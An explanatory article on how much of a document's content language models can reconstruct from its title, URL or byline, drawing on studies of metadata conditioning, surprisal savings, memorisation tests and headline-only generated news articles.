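# How much of a document's content language models can reconstruct from metadata alone

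## What metadata is and how a model can get from it to content

A document's metadata is the information about it other than its body text, such as its title, web address, publisher, author and date, or the name and task number of a dataset. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a fluent account of a document from a few words of metadata, and the account is sometimes right. A model that answers questions about a report may therefore never have been given the report. If a model can recite a novel from its title, it may have trained on a copy. *Reconstruction* here means any output that states a document's content when the model has no access to the body text.

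Take an invented newspaper address, with the byline Dana Whitlock:

`northfieldcourier.example/politics/2020/05/12/council-votes-to-delay-library-reopening`

The domain, the part before the first slash, belongs to a local paper, which suggests a sober tone, a few hundred words with some quotations, and perhaps a political leaning. Everything after the domain is the slug. This one opens with a section name, politics, so the story is probably more about the council than the libraries. The date that follows is in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which explains why the libraries had closed, a reason missing from the slug's wording. The last part repeats the headline, as slugs often do, and contains the main claim. The byline adds little unless the reporter has a public record. If Whitlock has covered council budgets for ten years, the story will probably mention money.

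Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Beyond URLs*. They say the domain usually corresponds to format and quality and the rest of the address to topic, so the slug acts as "a brief synopsis of the page". They trained small models with the full address, only the domain, or only the slug in front of each document. The full address gave the best average over nine general tests (47.7 per cent, against 47.2 and 46.9), and they conclude that the two parts complement each other. The gaps are small, and the tests measure what a model learned overall, not how well it could describe a page. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of models trained on news with its place of origin attached, notes that news addresses also carry geographic information through country codes, regional domains and the identity of the outlet. It adds that a publication date could likewise separate the competing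 answers to "Who is the president?"

### Next-word prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Training adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it assigns higher probability to real texts. The program writes by repeatedly picking a likely token and appending it. A model's *parametric knowledge* is the information it can produce from its weights alone, without the source text in its input. The *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing was added to the training data, so parametric knowledge ends there too.

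Metadata conditions the model's predictions. When the library address comes before the text, the model predicts p(x | address) instead of p(x), which makes "councillor" and "pandemic" more probable and "goalkeeper" less. *Surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, measures this effect, usually in bits. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand has about ten. The more metadata lowers the surprisal of a document's body, the more informative it is about the document.

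### CTRL and Grover

Two research groups built models around this idea in 2019. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on passages that each began with a "control code" for their origin. For one large collection of web pages, they also put each page's address at the start of its text. They then prompted the model with addresses of pages that did not exist.

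Given a made-up CNN web address containing the words "us-president-meets-british-pm", the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair when the year was 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron when it was 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May when it was 2018. For the words "star-spotted", it wrote about astronomy under CNN's domain and about an actress out in Manhattan under an entertainment site's domain. An interview with George Clooney was about his acting career in the style section and about the Trump administration in the politics section.

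These examples were hand-picked, and none had a real article to match, but they do contain checkable errors. The date in the address got the model only to the right era. The first address was dated 20 September 2007, almost three months after Blair left office, and the 2018 article announced a first meeting between Trump and May, who had met in January 2017.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) introduced Grover, a model built to study machine-written disinformation before it became common. Grover treats a news article as five fields: domain, date, authors, headline and body. Special markers open and close each field. The model can generate any field from any selection of the others. For example, it can write a body from a headline, then generate a fitting author, then replace the headline with a more suitable one.

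Five fields can come in 120 orders, too many for a model to learn well. Zellers and his co-authors therefore split the fields of each training article at random into two groups, kept a standard order within each group, and trained their model, Grover, to predict the first group and then the second. That leaves at most 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. To teach Grover to cope with missing metadata, they also dropped single fields 10 per cent of the time, and everything except the body 35 per cent of the time. The training articles came from 5,000 news domains and ran to March 2019. The test articles were from April 2019, so Grover could hardly have memorised them, but the metadata still made their bodies somewhat easier to predict.

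Most later models never received metadata in labelled fields. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, observe that developers normally discard source, author and timestamp when they prepare training text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an exception, an open model whose training examples each begin with a readable string giving content type, language, domain and source.

Ordinary training text also contains many addresses, headlines and bylines, for instance in link lists and bibliographies, and this seems to be enough for metadata to have some effect on what a model writes. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, had two models generate text freely after Wikipedia's domain name and scored the results for toxicity. The domain name lowered the scores of both models, but more for the one trained with addresses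 than for the one trained on plain text.

### Four routes from metadata to content

Most obviously, a model can recall the document itself. The Courier's article was in the training data, perhaps in several copies, and the headline is enough for the model to recall part of it.

A model can also recall texts about the document, such as reviews, press releases, rewrites by other outlets, and later papers that cite it. For a famous novel, this secondary material may well be longer than the novel. A model could therefore summarize the plot well without having processed a page of the book, so a good summary doesn't prove that the developer trained on the book itself. Both routes count as *recall*.

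*Inference* uses the words of the metadata and general knowledge, without any memory of the document. The simplest form is copying, which works because a page tends to repeat the words of its own address. Training loss falls faster when addresses are included, and Fan and colleagues, in *Beyond URLs*, attribute much of this to the "copying effect". In a more complex inference, a model might conclude that a library closed in May 2020 was closed because of the pandemic.

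The fourth route, also a form of inference, uses the conventions of a source or genre. Gao and colleagues give the example of pages about Tim Cook, which can be memes, biographies, interviews or financial reports depending on the site. Reports on local councils usually quote someone from each side, give the vote and mention what happens next. A model can supply all of these details for Northfield without any information about the place.

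The label of a source doesn't have to be meaningful for this to work. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name in the training data with a random string, the model averaged 56.7 per cent across ten tasks, the same as with the real names. They conclude that the label mainly serves to group documents. The experiment tested training efficiency, not the ability to guess content, but it suggests that a domain name meaningless to a human reader could still give a good deal of information to a model that has seen it many times.

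For a document published after a model's training cutoff, the two recall routes work only on passages quoted from older documents, while the other two routes remain open. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, needed a book that the model Llama 3.1 could not have been trained on, and chose *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent Hunger Games novel. They had to remove its repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" before they could use it.

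### Why one correct guess rarely reveals the route

Suppose a model receives the library address and answers that the council voted to keep the libraries shut because of the virus. Any of the four routes could produce that answer, and a reader can't tell from the answer which one the model used.

The same problem arises with single facts, where researchers have looked at it more closely. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, start from the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and the correct completion "Sweden". The model may have stored the author's birthplace, or it may complete any Swedish-sounding name that way. They went back to 1,209 correct completions by the model GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had treated as cases of recall. By their count 510 probably rested on such shortcuts, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model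 was unlikely to have memorised the fact. (The two groups may overlap, and obscurity here means few Wikipedia page views, which is only a proxy for how often a fact appears in training data.)

To separate the cases, Saynova and her co-authors counted an answer as confident only if it was among the model's top three for at least five phrasings of the question. They also asked about people who do not exist, since a confident answer about them could only come from a shortcut.

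An exact match in wording is better evidence of memorisation when the passage is long, but a model can produce short matches without having memorised the text. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. It produced the next ten tokens 7.54 per cent of the time for passages from the training data, and 1.84 per cent of the time for comparable passages from after the cutoff, which it could not have memorised. The rates for the next 50 tokens were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the one match behind the second figure was older text that had been in the training data.

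Getting a model to output a famous line can also be mistaken for evidence that it memorised the line. Earlier researchers had searched for short, odd prompts that make a model output a chosen sentence, and had succeeded with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then got the same model to output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after its training cutoff. The method's success with Gretzky's line is therefore not evidence that the model memorised it, although it may well have.

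Their models had real text or specially optimised prompts to work from, not just metadata, so the percentages do not carry over to titles and addresses, but the same reasoning applies. Recall is evident when a model does better on documents it may have seen than on similar ones it cannot have seen, and detecting that difference takes many documents or a long stretch of one. Failure to reproduce content is only weak evidence that the model has not memorised it, since a model can hold information that a given prompt fails to bring out.

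### Five levels of reconstruction

"The model knew what the article said" can mean very different things. Suppose the Courier's article exists and reads as in the right-hand column.

| Level | What the output has to match | The library article |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject area | Local government and public libraries during the pandemic |
| Gist | The main point, in any words | The council voted to keep the libraries shut for longer than planned |
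| Specific claims | Particular statements in the body | The reason was the cost of protective screens, and the head of the library service opposed the delay |
| Exact figures and names | Numbers, dates, people, places | The vote was 7 to 4, Ruth Adeyemi proposed the motion, and the new date is 6 July |
| Wording | The sentences themselves | "Northfield's four libraries will stay dark until July after a bad-tempered meeting on Monday night." |

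The slug almost states the topic and the gist, but a plausible guess about the document's specific claims can still be false. Most models, and most people, would give the risk of infection as the reason for the delay, which is wrong here. Someone who checked that answer against the address alone could not detect the error.

A model can guess some figures easily, so a correct figure doesn't always show recall. If all eleven members of a council vote and the motion passes, there are six possible results, from 6–5 to 11–0. A model that gave each result equal probability would guess 7–4 one time in six, a surprisal of about 2.6 bits. The new opening date is harder to guess, with odds of perhaps one in sixty, or about six bits, and the name of an obscure councillor is harder still.

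Names in metadata can let a model add facts it already knows about the people named. *Show, Write, and Retrieve* (Zhang, Gu and Plummer, 2023) discusses a New York Times article headlined "Angelina Jolie Will Be Visiting Professor at London School of Economics". The body calls her an Oscar winner and a United Nations special envoy, which a model could add from general knowledge of the actress. It also says that she would be one of four visiting professors at the school's Center for Women, Peace and Security, which a model could not work out from the headline or her fame. Zhang and colleagues found that their models predicted an article's text better when given a list of the names in it.

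A model can need far less information to reach a document's gist than to reproduce its wording. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) had models try to work out the central idea of recent deep-learning papers without their titles, after a title-based screening for papers the models might have memorised. The model asks multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the answer, and each pick adds its surprisal, in bits, to the total. Across 87 papers, the open model GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102 bits to reach the idea. It needed 1,147 bits to spell out the summary word for word.

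One proposal passed as equivalent to the paper *SkillNet* because it described a shared infrastructure of skills for AI systems, organised by an ontology. It left out the name SkillNet and the fact that some of the skills come from GitHub repositories. So a proposal can get the gist right and still lack the names and details. A title would presumably have supplied some of those 102 bits in advance, since it gives the answers to the first few questions.

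The levels are ordered by how hard they are to infer. Recall doesn't have to follow that order. For example, a model could reproduce the much-quoted first sentence of a novel exactly and still get the plot wrong.

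## How much a title or address lowers the surprise of the text

To measure how much a title or address tells a model about a text, take the real body of a document, have the model score it once with the metadata in front and once without, and subtract one total from the other. For metadata m and body tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the saving in bits is

saving = Σₜ [ log₂ p(xₜ | m, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

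where the sum runs over every token of the body. Tokens that the metadata makes more probable add to the sum, and tokens that it makes less probable subtract from it, so a misleading headline can have a negative saving.

Suppose the Northfield article is 800 tokens long and has 4 bits of surprisal per token without its title, or 3,200 bits in all. The title lowers the surprisal of each of the first 100 tokens by 1 bit and of each of the other 700 by 0.05 bits. The total reduction is 100 + 35 = 135 bits, about 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the best published measurement is of the same order. Even with the title, a model can't be expected to infer the wording of an article it has never processed. If it sampled tokens from its own probabilities, it would produce this exact text on average once in 2³²⁰⁰ attempts without the title and once in 2³⁰⁶⁵ with it.

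There is a limit to what a short title can save. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | m) / p(x) = p(m | x) / p(m)

and the logarithm of the left-hand side is the saving. Since p(m | x) is at most one, the saving is at most −log₂ p(m), which is the surprisal of the title itself. A title can't provide more information about an article than it contains. A headline of 20 tokens at 7 bits each contains 140 bits, so the 135 bits in the example are close to the most it could save. (This assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. In real models they are only roughly so, and the limit is a guide.)

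### News articles with and without their metadata

The most direct test of titles is in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023). Verma, Tomlin and Klein studied whether writers spread information evenly over a document, and checked whether titles affected their answer. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 news articles. One copy received only the bodies, while the other received each title, a line break and then the body. They plotted the average surprisal at each word position of the test articles, excluding the title words.

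The title made the opening words much easier to predict, but after 100 words the advantage was marginal. The result is given as a curve, with no total in bits. The title also explained a slight rise in surprisal near the start of the articles. News stories probably begin by repeating the headline, which a model given the title can easily predict, and then move on to details the headline left out.

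Verma and colleagues suggest that news titles contain too little information to make a whole article much easier to predict. That fits the limit above, but the curve also flattens because, by the hundredth word, the version without titles has processed the opening of the story, which usually states whatever the headline states. The formula counts only information in the title that the earlier text has not already supplied.

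A model that has to guess the eighth paragraph from the title alone may do much better than a model that has nothing. Reconstruction is this kind of task, because there is no earlier text to take the title's place. The curve therefore does not show that a title is useless for guessing later paragraphs.

The articles all date from after GPT-2's original training, so the model could not have memorised them during that stage. But the researchers drew the articles for its further training and the test articles at random from the same collection, which may well contain several reports of one event, or one agency story from several outlets. Most of the saving probably comes from inference, but some may come from recall of related articles.

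Zellers and colleagues measured the perplexity of Grover, the 2019 news model with separate fields for metadata, on the bodies of their test articles, with all the metadata fields and with none. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The metadata lowered Grover's perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

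The largest Grover model had a perplexity of 8.7 with metadata, or 3.12 bits per token. If its perplexity without metadata was 0.6 to 0.9 points higher, metadata lowered the surprise by about 0.10 to 0.14 bits per token, or 3 to 4 per cent. For an 800-token article, that is roughly 80 to 110 bits.

Training on news made a much bigger difference than the metadata did. The two smaller Grover models had perplexities more than five points lower than GPT-2 models of the same design and size. Zellers and his co-authors say this is possibly because GPT-2's training data also included other kinds of text. Much of what makes a news article predictable is common to news articles in general. Verma and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared GPT-2 before and after its further training. The improvement was largest at the start of an article, where they suggest the original model still had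 to identify the kind of text. With a familiar domain name, a model could presumably do this before the first word.

Grover received either all the fields or none, so its results do not show how much a byline lowers the surprise of the text, but the reduction has an upper limit. If the Courier has 16 reporters who write equally often, and the model already has the domain, Dana Whitlock's name contains log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The name can lower the surprise of the whole article by at most 4 bits, however distinctive Whitlock's subjects and style are.

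In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues tested the reverse, predicting the author from the text. They took 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 authors and trained small classifiers to name the author from a language model's internal state after at most 100 tokens. Classifiers using the model's later layers were right every time. The text of these articles therefore depends heavily on who wrote it, and a byline might lower its surprise by close to the maximum, which is only 3.7 bits for 13 equally frequent authors. A byline probably matters more without a title or domain, since it then also gives information about the subject and the publication.

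### Addresses in front of training text

Several groups have put addresses in front of training documents to try to make training more efficient. Their main results are mostly scores on general tests, which don't measure how much an address reveals about a page. Some of the studies also recorded how well the models predicted the text, which is much closer to measuring how many bits an address saves.

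Fan and colleagues, in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They put a full address, a score for educational quality, or a label for topic and format in front of 90 per cent of the text, and left the rest without metadata. They calculated the loss only on the pages' own text, so that the runs were comparable. Only the addresses lowered perplexity during training. Their greater length doesn't seem to be the reason, since adding scores and labels to them brought no further improvement.

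One simple explanation is that a label cannot save more bits, on average, than it contains. With 24 topics and 24 formats, there were 576 possible labels, so a label contains 9.2 bits if all are equally common, and fewer on average if they are not. Over a page of 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.01 bits per token, which would hardly show on a training curve. An address with eight or ten words in its slug contains several times as much information.

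Fan and colleagues, in *Beyond URLs*, used almost the same set-up to find out which part of the address was responsible. When only the slug was placed before the text, training loss fell nearly as fast as with the full address. This fits the copying effect, because text taken from a web page often starts with the page's headline, and the slug often repeats that headline. Part of the improvement may therefore come from predicting words that a reader could already see in the address.

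Slugs clearly lowered the loss, but the model trained with them averaged only 0.2 points more on the nine tests than the standard model, which scored 46.7 per cent. A two-digit quality score raised the average to 47.3 without visibly speeding up the fall in loss. The part of the address common to almost every page, "https://", received most of the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier token affects a prediction), but it left the average at 46.6.

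A kind of metadata can therefore make pages easier to predict without producing a better model, or improve the model with no noticeable effect on prediction. Prediction matters more for reconstruction, and the slug is the part of the address that helps most with it. Test scores are the better guide for training a good general model, and the domain did slightly better than the slug on those.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test average that the standard model reached after 100 billion. This shows that the model learned faster, not that an address contains 40 per cent of the information on its page. The gain also depended on the prompts. When each question came with five worked examples, the model trained with addresses had a final average of 47.8 per cent, compared with 46.7 for the standard model. Without examples,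 the averages were 46.9 and 46.7, which Fan and colleagues do not count as a noticeable difference.

### Why MeCo and *Beyond URLs* seem to disagree about slugs

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". The model receives each document's domain along with its text during the first 90 per cent of training, and plain text during the last 10 per cent so it can work without metadata afterwards. After 160 billion tokens, a MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 per cent over ten tests, against 55.7 for a standard model. The MeCo model matched a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens.

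Full addresses gave 56.8 per cent, so adding the slug to the domain barely raised the score. Another version, which had only what the researchers call the "URL suffix", scored 56.2 per cent. The suffix here is the ending of the domain, such as "org", whereas *Beyond URLs* uses the word for everything after the domain. Gao and his co-authors did not test slugs by themselves, so their results don't show whether slugs are worse than domains.

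The larger difference is in what the two studies measured. *Beyond URLs* reports the training loss of a model that has the address in its input and can copy words from the slug into its predictions. MeCo reports the test scores of a model that no longer receives addresses, so they can help only through what the model learned from documents labelled by source. The full slug probably did so little for MeCo because it usually belongs to a single page, while a domain can group many pages.

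MeCo's perplexity on held-out text was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model. Training with domains did not make the model better at predicting text in general, although it did improve the model's test results.

The size of MeCo's benefit is also uncertain. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues found that MeCo and standard training had the same average score, 46.7 per cent, when models were given five examples in the prompt. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software could explain the lack of improvement. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but by repeating the final stage of training, they estimated that the average varies by only about 0.1 points.

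Ordinary web text is too varied for anyone to measure exactly how much information a label contains, so Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, invented a language. A grammar with five levels of rules generated each sentence, and a random choice at each level determined which of two sets of rules applied. The metadata was the list of choices, so a complete list contained exactly five bits. Some models received no metadata in training. Others received one, three or all five choices with half of their sentences, and blanks with the rest.

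The models trained with metadata predicted the sentences much better when the metadata was in the input, but without it they did no better than the model that had never had it. This is the clearest evidence that metadata lowers surprisal by being in the input, and that training with metadata does not by itself make unlabelled text easier to predict.

Training with metadata also made the models worse at continuing short prompts that lacked it. Higuchi and colleagues gave the models the first few symbols of a sentence, without metadata, and had them finish it. With five symbols, the model trained without metadata produced a grammatical sentence 81 per cent of the time, and the model trained with all five choices never did. With 25 symbols, the rates were 82 and 83 per cent. A model that depends on labels does badly without them until it has enough text to infer them. That may be why the models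 in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* needed long prompts to show a benefit. It also fits the news experiment, in which the title helped little once the model had the opening of the story.

Some developers now use metadata at a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a 196-billion-parameter model that received metadata throughout its initial training. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, its developer, StepFun, trained it to predict both the metadata and the text. After that, StepFun trained it to predict only the text that followed the metadata, so the loss became −Σ log p(xₜ | m, x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the first half of the saving formula. StepFun reports no comparable loss without metadata, so the saving is unknown.

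### What a small saving can hide

The saving of 4 per cent understates how much the title reveals about what happened, because surprisal counts every token, including "the", the second half of a familiar name and the choice between "said" and "told reporters". Most of the 3,200 bits in the Northfield example concern how the reporter phrased the story, which matters little to a reader who wants to know what happened.

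Suppose that after "The council voted to", the model gives "delay" a probability of one in thirty without the slug and nine in ten with it. The slug then saves log₂ 27, or just under 5 bits, on that word. This is only about 0.15 per cent of the article's total, but it makes the main fact of the story predictable. The slug saves almost nothing on the 7–4 vote or the new opening date, which together hold fewer than ten bits but are details someone might ask about. Scoring only facts extracted from an article, instead of all its words, partly corrects for this mismatch between a fact's bits and its importance.

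The average also doesn't measure whether a model's additions are true. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues amplified the effect of metadata to steer what their models wrote. At each step they took the difference between the model's scores for the next token with and without the metadata, multiplied it by a factor γ, and added the result to the scores without metadata. Apart from a normalising constant, this difference is what the saving formula adds up. A factor of 1 gives the normal effect of the metadata, and a larger factor amplifies it.

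Given a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, a model finished the sentence "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with "his taste in makeup" at γ = 2 and with too much jewellery at γ = 4. Given the address of a medical news site, a model completed "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and X-rays, neither of which came from Paris. The models were small and the effect was deliberately strong, but the examples show that a label containing only a few bits can change the subject of a whole passage while the facts become less accurate.

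Gao and colleagues found that a suitable domain can also improve a model's answers. Their MeCo model answered 54.7 per cent of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no address, 60.9 per cent after the domain of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent after that of the message board 4chan. The domains held no information about the particular questions, so they presumably changed how likely the model was to write the kind of text in which correct answers appear. In a similar test with invented domains, the average score of a standard model, trained without addresses as labels, rose only from 55.7 to 55.8 per cent over ten tasks.

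The news and web measurements come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models predict text better both with and without a title, so a title could lower the surprise by more or less than it does for these smaller models. Larger models may, for example, infer more from the names in a headline, but they may also need fewer words of the body to work out what the headline said.

The saving is also a poor measure of recall. Suppose a model has memorised an 800-token speech. Without the title, the opening words might have 60 bits of surprisal in total, and the rest almost none once the model can identify the speech. With the title, the whole text has almost none. The title therefore saves about 60 bits, less than half the saving in the unfamiliar news article example, even though the model can reproduce the speech from its title. The evidence of memorisation is the very low surprisal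 that remains when the title is given.

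## Articles written from headlines, compared with the real ones

*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) tries to measure how much of a text's content comes from its author when a chatbot may have written the sentences. To separate content from phrasing, the researchers reduced each of 100 news articles to a list of facts, had a model write a new article from the list, and measured the surprisal of the new article instead of the original. Their baseline was the article a model writes when it has only the headline, so the study also gives some idea of how close a model can get to the real story from its headline.

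The name comes from value over replacement player, a baseball statistic that compares a player with one the team could get for almost nothing.

### How the method works

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, does all the writing, extracting and scoring. For each real article, the steps are:

1. Llama writes a reference article from the headline, within 10 per cent of the real article's length.
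2. It extracts a list of facts from each of the two articles. Every fact has the same fields: a subject, a verb, the rest of the claim, and any quantity, date or quotation. The real article has to yield as many facts as the reference did.
3. Llama writes new articles from each list, with the same headline and about the same length.
4. It scores each new article by how probable the text is given the headline, without the facts.
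5. A statistical test compares the two sets of scores. If the articles built from the real facts score lower, the program deletes some facts from both lists and goes back to step 3.
6. When the test no longer finds a difference, the procedure stops. The result is the share of the facts that are gone by then, from 0 to 1.

The score in step 4 is the negative average surprisal per token, so a low score means high surprisal. Llama wrote every text it scores, so the reporter's style should have little influence. A dictionary tool also replaces each verb with a standard synonym, which leaves less of the original wording.

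At each step, the program greedily drops the fact from the real article whose removal raises the average score most. It then drops the fact from the reference list whose removal brings the two averages closest together. The test runs at eleven points, from 100 per cent of the facts remaining down to none, in steps of 10 percentage points.

The test is a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every score in one set with every score in the other and counts how often the real article has the lower score. If the real facts made no difference, that would happen in about half of the pairs. In their worked example, Sharma and her colleagues had 64 scores on each side, from eight extractions with eight new articles each. With that many scores and their 5 per cent threshold, the test detects a difference when the real article has the lower score in about 58 per cent of the pairs.

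The main finding is that the real articles had a median score of 0.7 and a mean of 0.67. Other articles that Llama wrote from the same headlines had a median of 0.0 and a mean of 0.07, and none scored higher than the real article with the same headline. Their median of 0.0 was almost guaranteed because they came from the same model and prompt as the references, so it serves as a check that the method works.

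Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the method responds to content or to style. They had Llama condense the real articles to bullet points and expand them again, or translate them into German or Korean and back. They then compared whole sets of 100 articles, with one rewrite of each real article. The real, bullet-point and German sets all scored 1.0, and the Korean set scored 0.9. Heavy rewriting therefore made almost no difference to the score, as it should if the method responds to content.

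The opposite check went less well. Articles that a different model, Qwen 3 8B, wrote from the headlines scored 0.5, and Llama's own articles scored 0.6 after a paraphrasing program reworded them. Both should have scored close to zero, because neither set contained anything from the real stories. Sharma and colleagues mainly blame leftover style, and stricter extraction did narrow the gap between Llama's articles and the paraphrased ones by 72 per cent. Qwen may also have made up details that Llama would not have, and the method cannot tell whether an unlikely detail is true.

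### The facts that a headline did not supply

The worked example is a report headlined "Venezuela detains six military, police officials: family members, activists". In one of the eight extractions Llama listed ten facts, of which three remained when the procedure stopped. The authorities had arrested six members of the military and police over the weekend. President Nicolás Maduro denied holding political prisoners. He also accused the opposition of stirring up violence. The program had deleted the other seven, in this order:

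1. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, called on Maduro to release people arrested for peaceful protest.
2. The authorities detained Rafael Costa in Guarenas.
3. They arrested Miguel Sisco Mora in a car park in Guatire.
4. Stephanie Sisco demanded to know where her father was.
5. Maduro said he would take the UN's concerns seriously.
6. Tamara Suju said that two senior officials of a forensic police unit were under arrest.
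7. The group Penal Forum reported the arrest of two retired air force colonels in Caracas.

The three remaining facts convey only the topic and gist. One repeats the headline, and the two statements by Maduro would fit almost any story about arrests in Venezuela. The deleted facts are mostly specific claims that include names and places.

Stephanie Sisco's demand is partly predictable from the headline. It mentions family members, so a model could easily invent a relative asking where a detained officer is, but it would get the name wrong, and the method gives no partial credit. Maduro's promise to take the UN seriously contains no unfamiliar name, but it may have been surprising because it is out of character. A model that goes by what Maduro usually says would probably have him reject the criticism.

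This is one article, but a much larger experiment found a similar pattern by another method. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, trained a detector on outlines of about a million web documents to classify whether a text's ideas, as opposed to its wording, came from a person or a model. They then had GPT-5.6 models write new documents from prompts based on existing ones. The detector attributed 94.9 per cent of the results to AI when the prompt gave only the topic of a human-written document, but only 6.8 per cent when it gave a full outline. This share fell most when the prompts began to include what each part said, and not just what kind of part it was. So a model given only a topic produces material that differs systematically from what people had written, even if it gets the structure right. The detector was more likely to classify an idea as human if it included a specific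 source that a reader could look up, such as Penal Forum.

A headline gives a model more information than a topic does, but still not much. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, calculated what share of a generated text's surprisal the prompt accounts for, with the remainder coming from the model. Their news articles averaged 533 words, with titles of 9 words and summaries of 78. A title accounted for more of the generated article than a bare subject did, but less than a summary.

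### What a score of 0.7 does not mean

The figure of 0.7 marks the point at which the remaining real facts no longer make a detectable difference to the average probability of a whole article. It doesn't mean that the model got 70 per cent of the facts wrong, because the procedure never checks whether the reference article contains any of the real facts. A fact that Llama would never have guessed can remain if it takes up only a few words, and a guessable one can disappear along with the names in it. The list of facts may also be incomplete, since its length depends on how many facts Llama found in its own article.

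The number of new articles matters too. With 16 scores on each side instead of 64, the real article would need to have the lower score in about 67 per cent of pairs, not 58, before the test detected a difference. The procedure would tend to stop earlier and give a lower result. Someone who paid for more computing could raise the median above 0.7 without changing a single article. The comparison of whole sets shows how much the set-up matters, since the same kind of real articles that had a median of 0.7 one by one scored 1.0 together. (Even a 1.0 doesn't mean that the headline was useless. With no facts left, both sets of new articles come from the headline alone, so the test can hardly separate them. A score of 1.0 usually means that the difference was still there with a tenth of the facts left.)

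The order of deletion also affects the result. Sharma and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation because it always deletes the last fact in the list, and the Venezuela article then scored 1.0 instead of 0.7. Across the real articles, the two versions had a rank correlation of only 0.27, where 1 means that they put the articles in the same order and 0 means no relation. The gap between real and generated articles seems reliable, but the score of any one article is not.

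Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model by current standards. A larger one would have more background on Venezuelan politics and might give some of the deleted facts a higher probability. But its predictions would also be sharper, which could make the remaining facts stand out more. It's hard to say which effect would be larger.

Finally, the articles come from a collection published in 2020, four years before Llama 3.1 came out. Llama may have been trained on some of them, or on other reports of the same events. It would then assign the real facts a higher probability, which would lower the scores, so articles that the model could not have seen might well score higher than 0.7. The result reflects both inference from the headline and an unknown amount of recall.

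Sharma and colleagues also tested 200 persuasive essays by school students, with the essay question in place of the headline. The scores were lower than for news, although the paper gives no average. They suggest that students use fewer little-known facts than journalists do. This seems right, since most essays on whether schools should ban phones will mention distraction, and so will a model's version. If the same holds for professional writing, a model should get closer to an opinion piece from its title than to a news report from its headline. But an essay question usually gives more information about what the text must discuss than a title does, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

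### Articles that pass as real

Earlier studies mostly tested whether people could tell a generated article from a real one. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers had the model write an article of about 200 words for each of 25 titles and subtitles from the news site Newser. The real articles were not in the training data. Around 80 people in the United States then read each title with either the real article or the generated one, and judged whether a person or a model had written it. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Accuracy was 86 per cent for articles from a deliberately bad model. A second test with 12 longer Reuters stories also gave 52 per cent.

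The most convincing GPT-3 article was titled "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split" and subtitled "Those who oppose gay marriage will form their own denomination". Only 12 per cent of the verdicts on it were correct. The original, Newser's *United Methodists Agree to Historic Split* (2020), is still online, so readers can compare the two. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Methodists propose split in gay marriage, clergy impasse* (2020) gives more detail on how the plan came about, The Humanist's *The Methodist Split* (2020) describes the earlier vote, and United Methodists of Greater New Jersey's *Protocol of Reconciliation and Grace announced January 3* (2020) gives the size of the church.

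| | GPT-3's article | The real events |
|---|---|---|
| How the plan came about | Two days of intense debate | A panel of 16 began meeting in October, with a mediator |
| Who will leave | Opponents of stricter rules on gay clergy and weddings | Traditionalists who support the restrictions |
| Earlier vote | In May, delegates strengthened the ban on gay clergy and decided to discipline those who hold same-sex weddings | In February 2019, delegates kept the ban and added stricter penalties for holding same-sex weddings |
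| Members | 12.5 million | More than 13 million |
| Money for the new denomination | Nothing | $25 million over four years |
| Newspaper cited | The Washington Post | The Washington Post |

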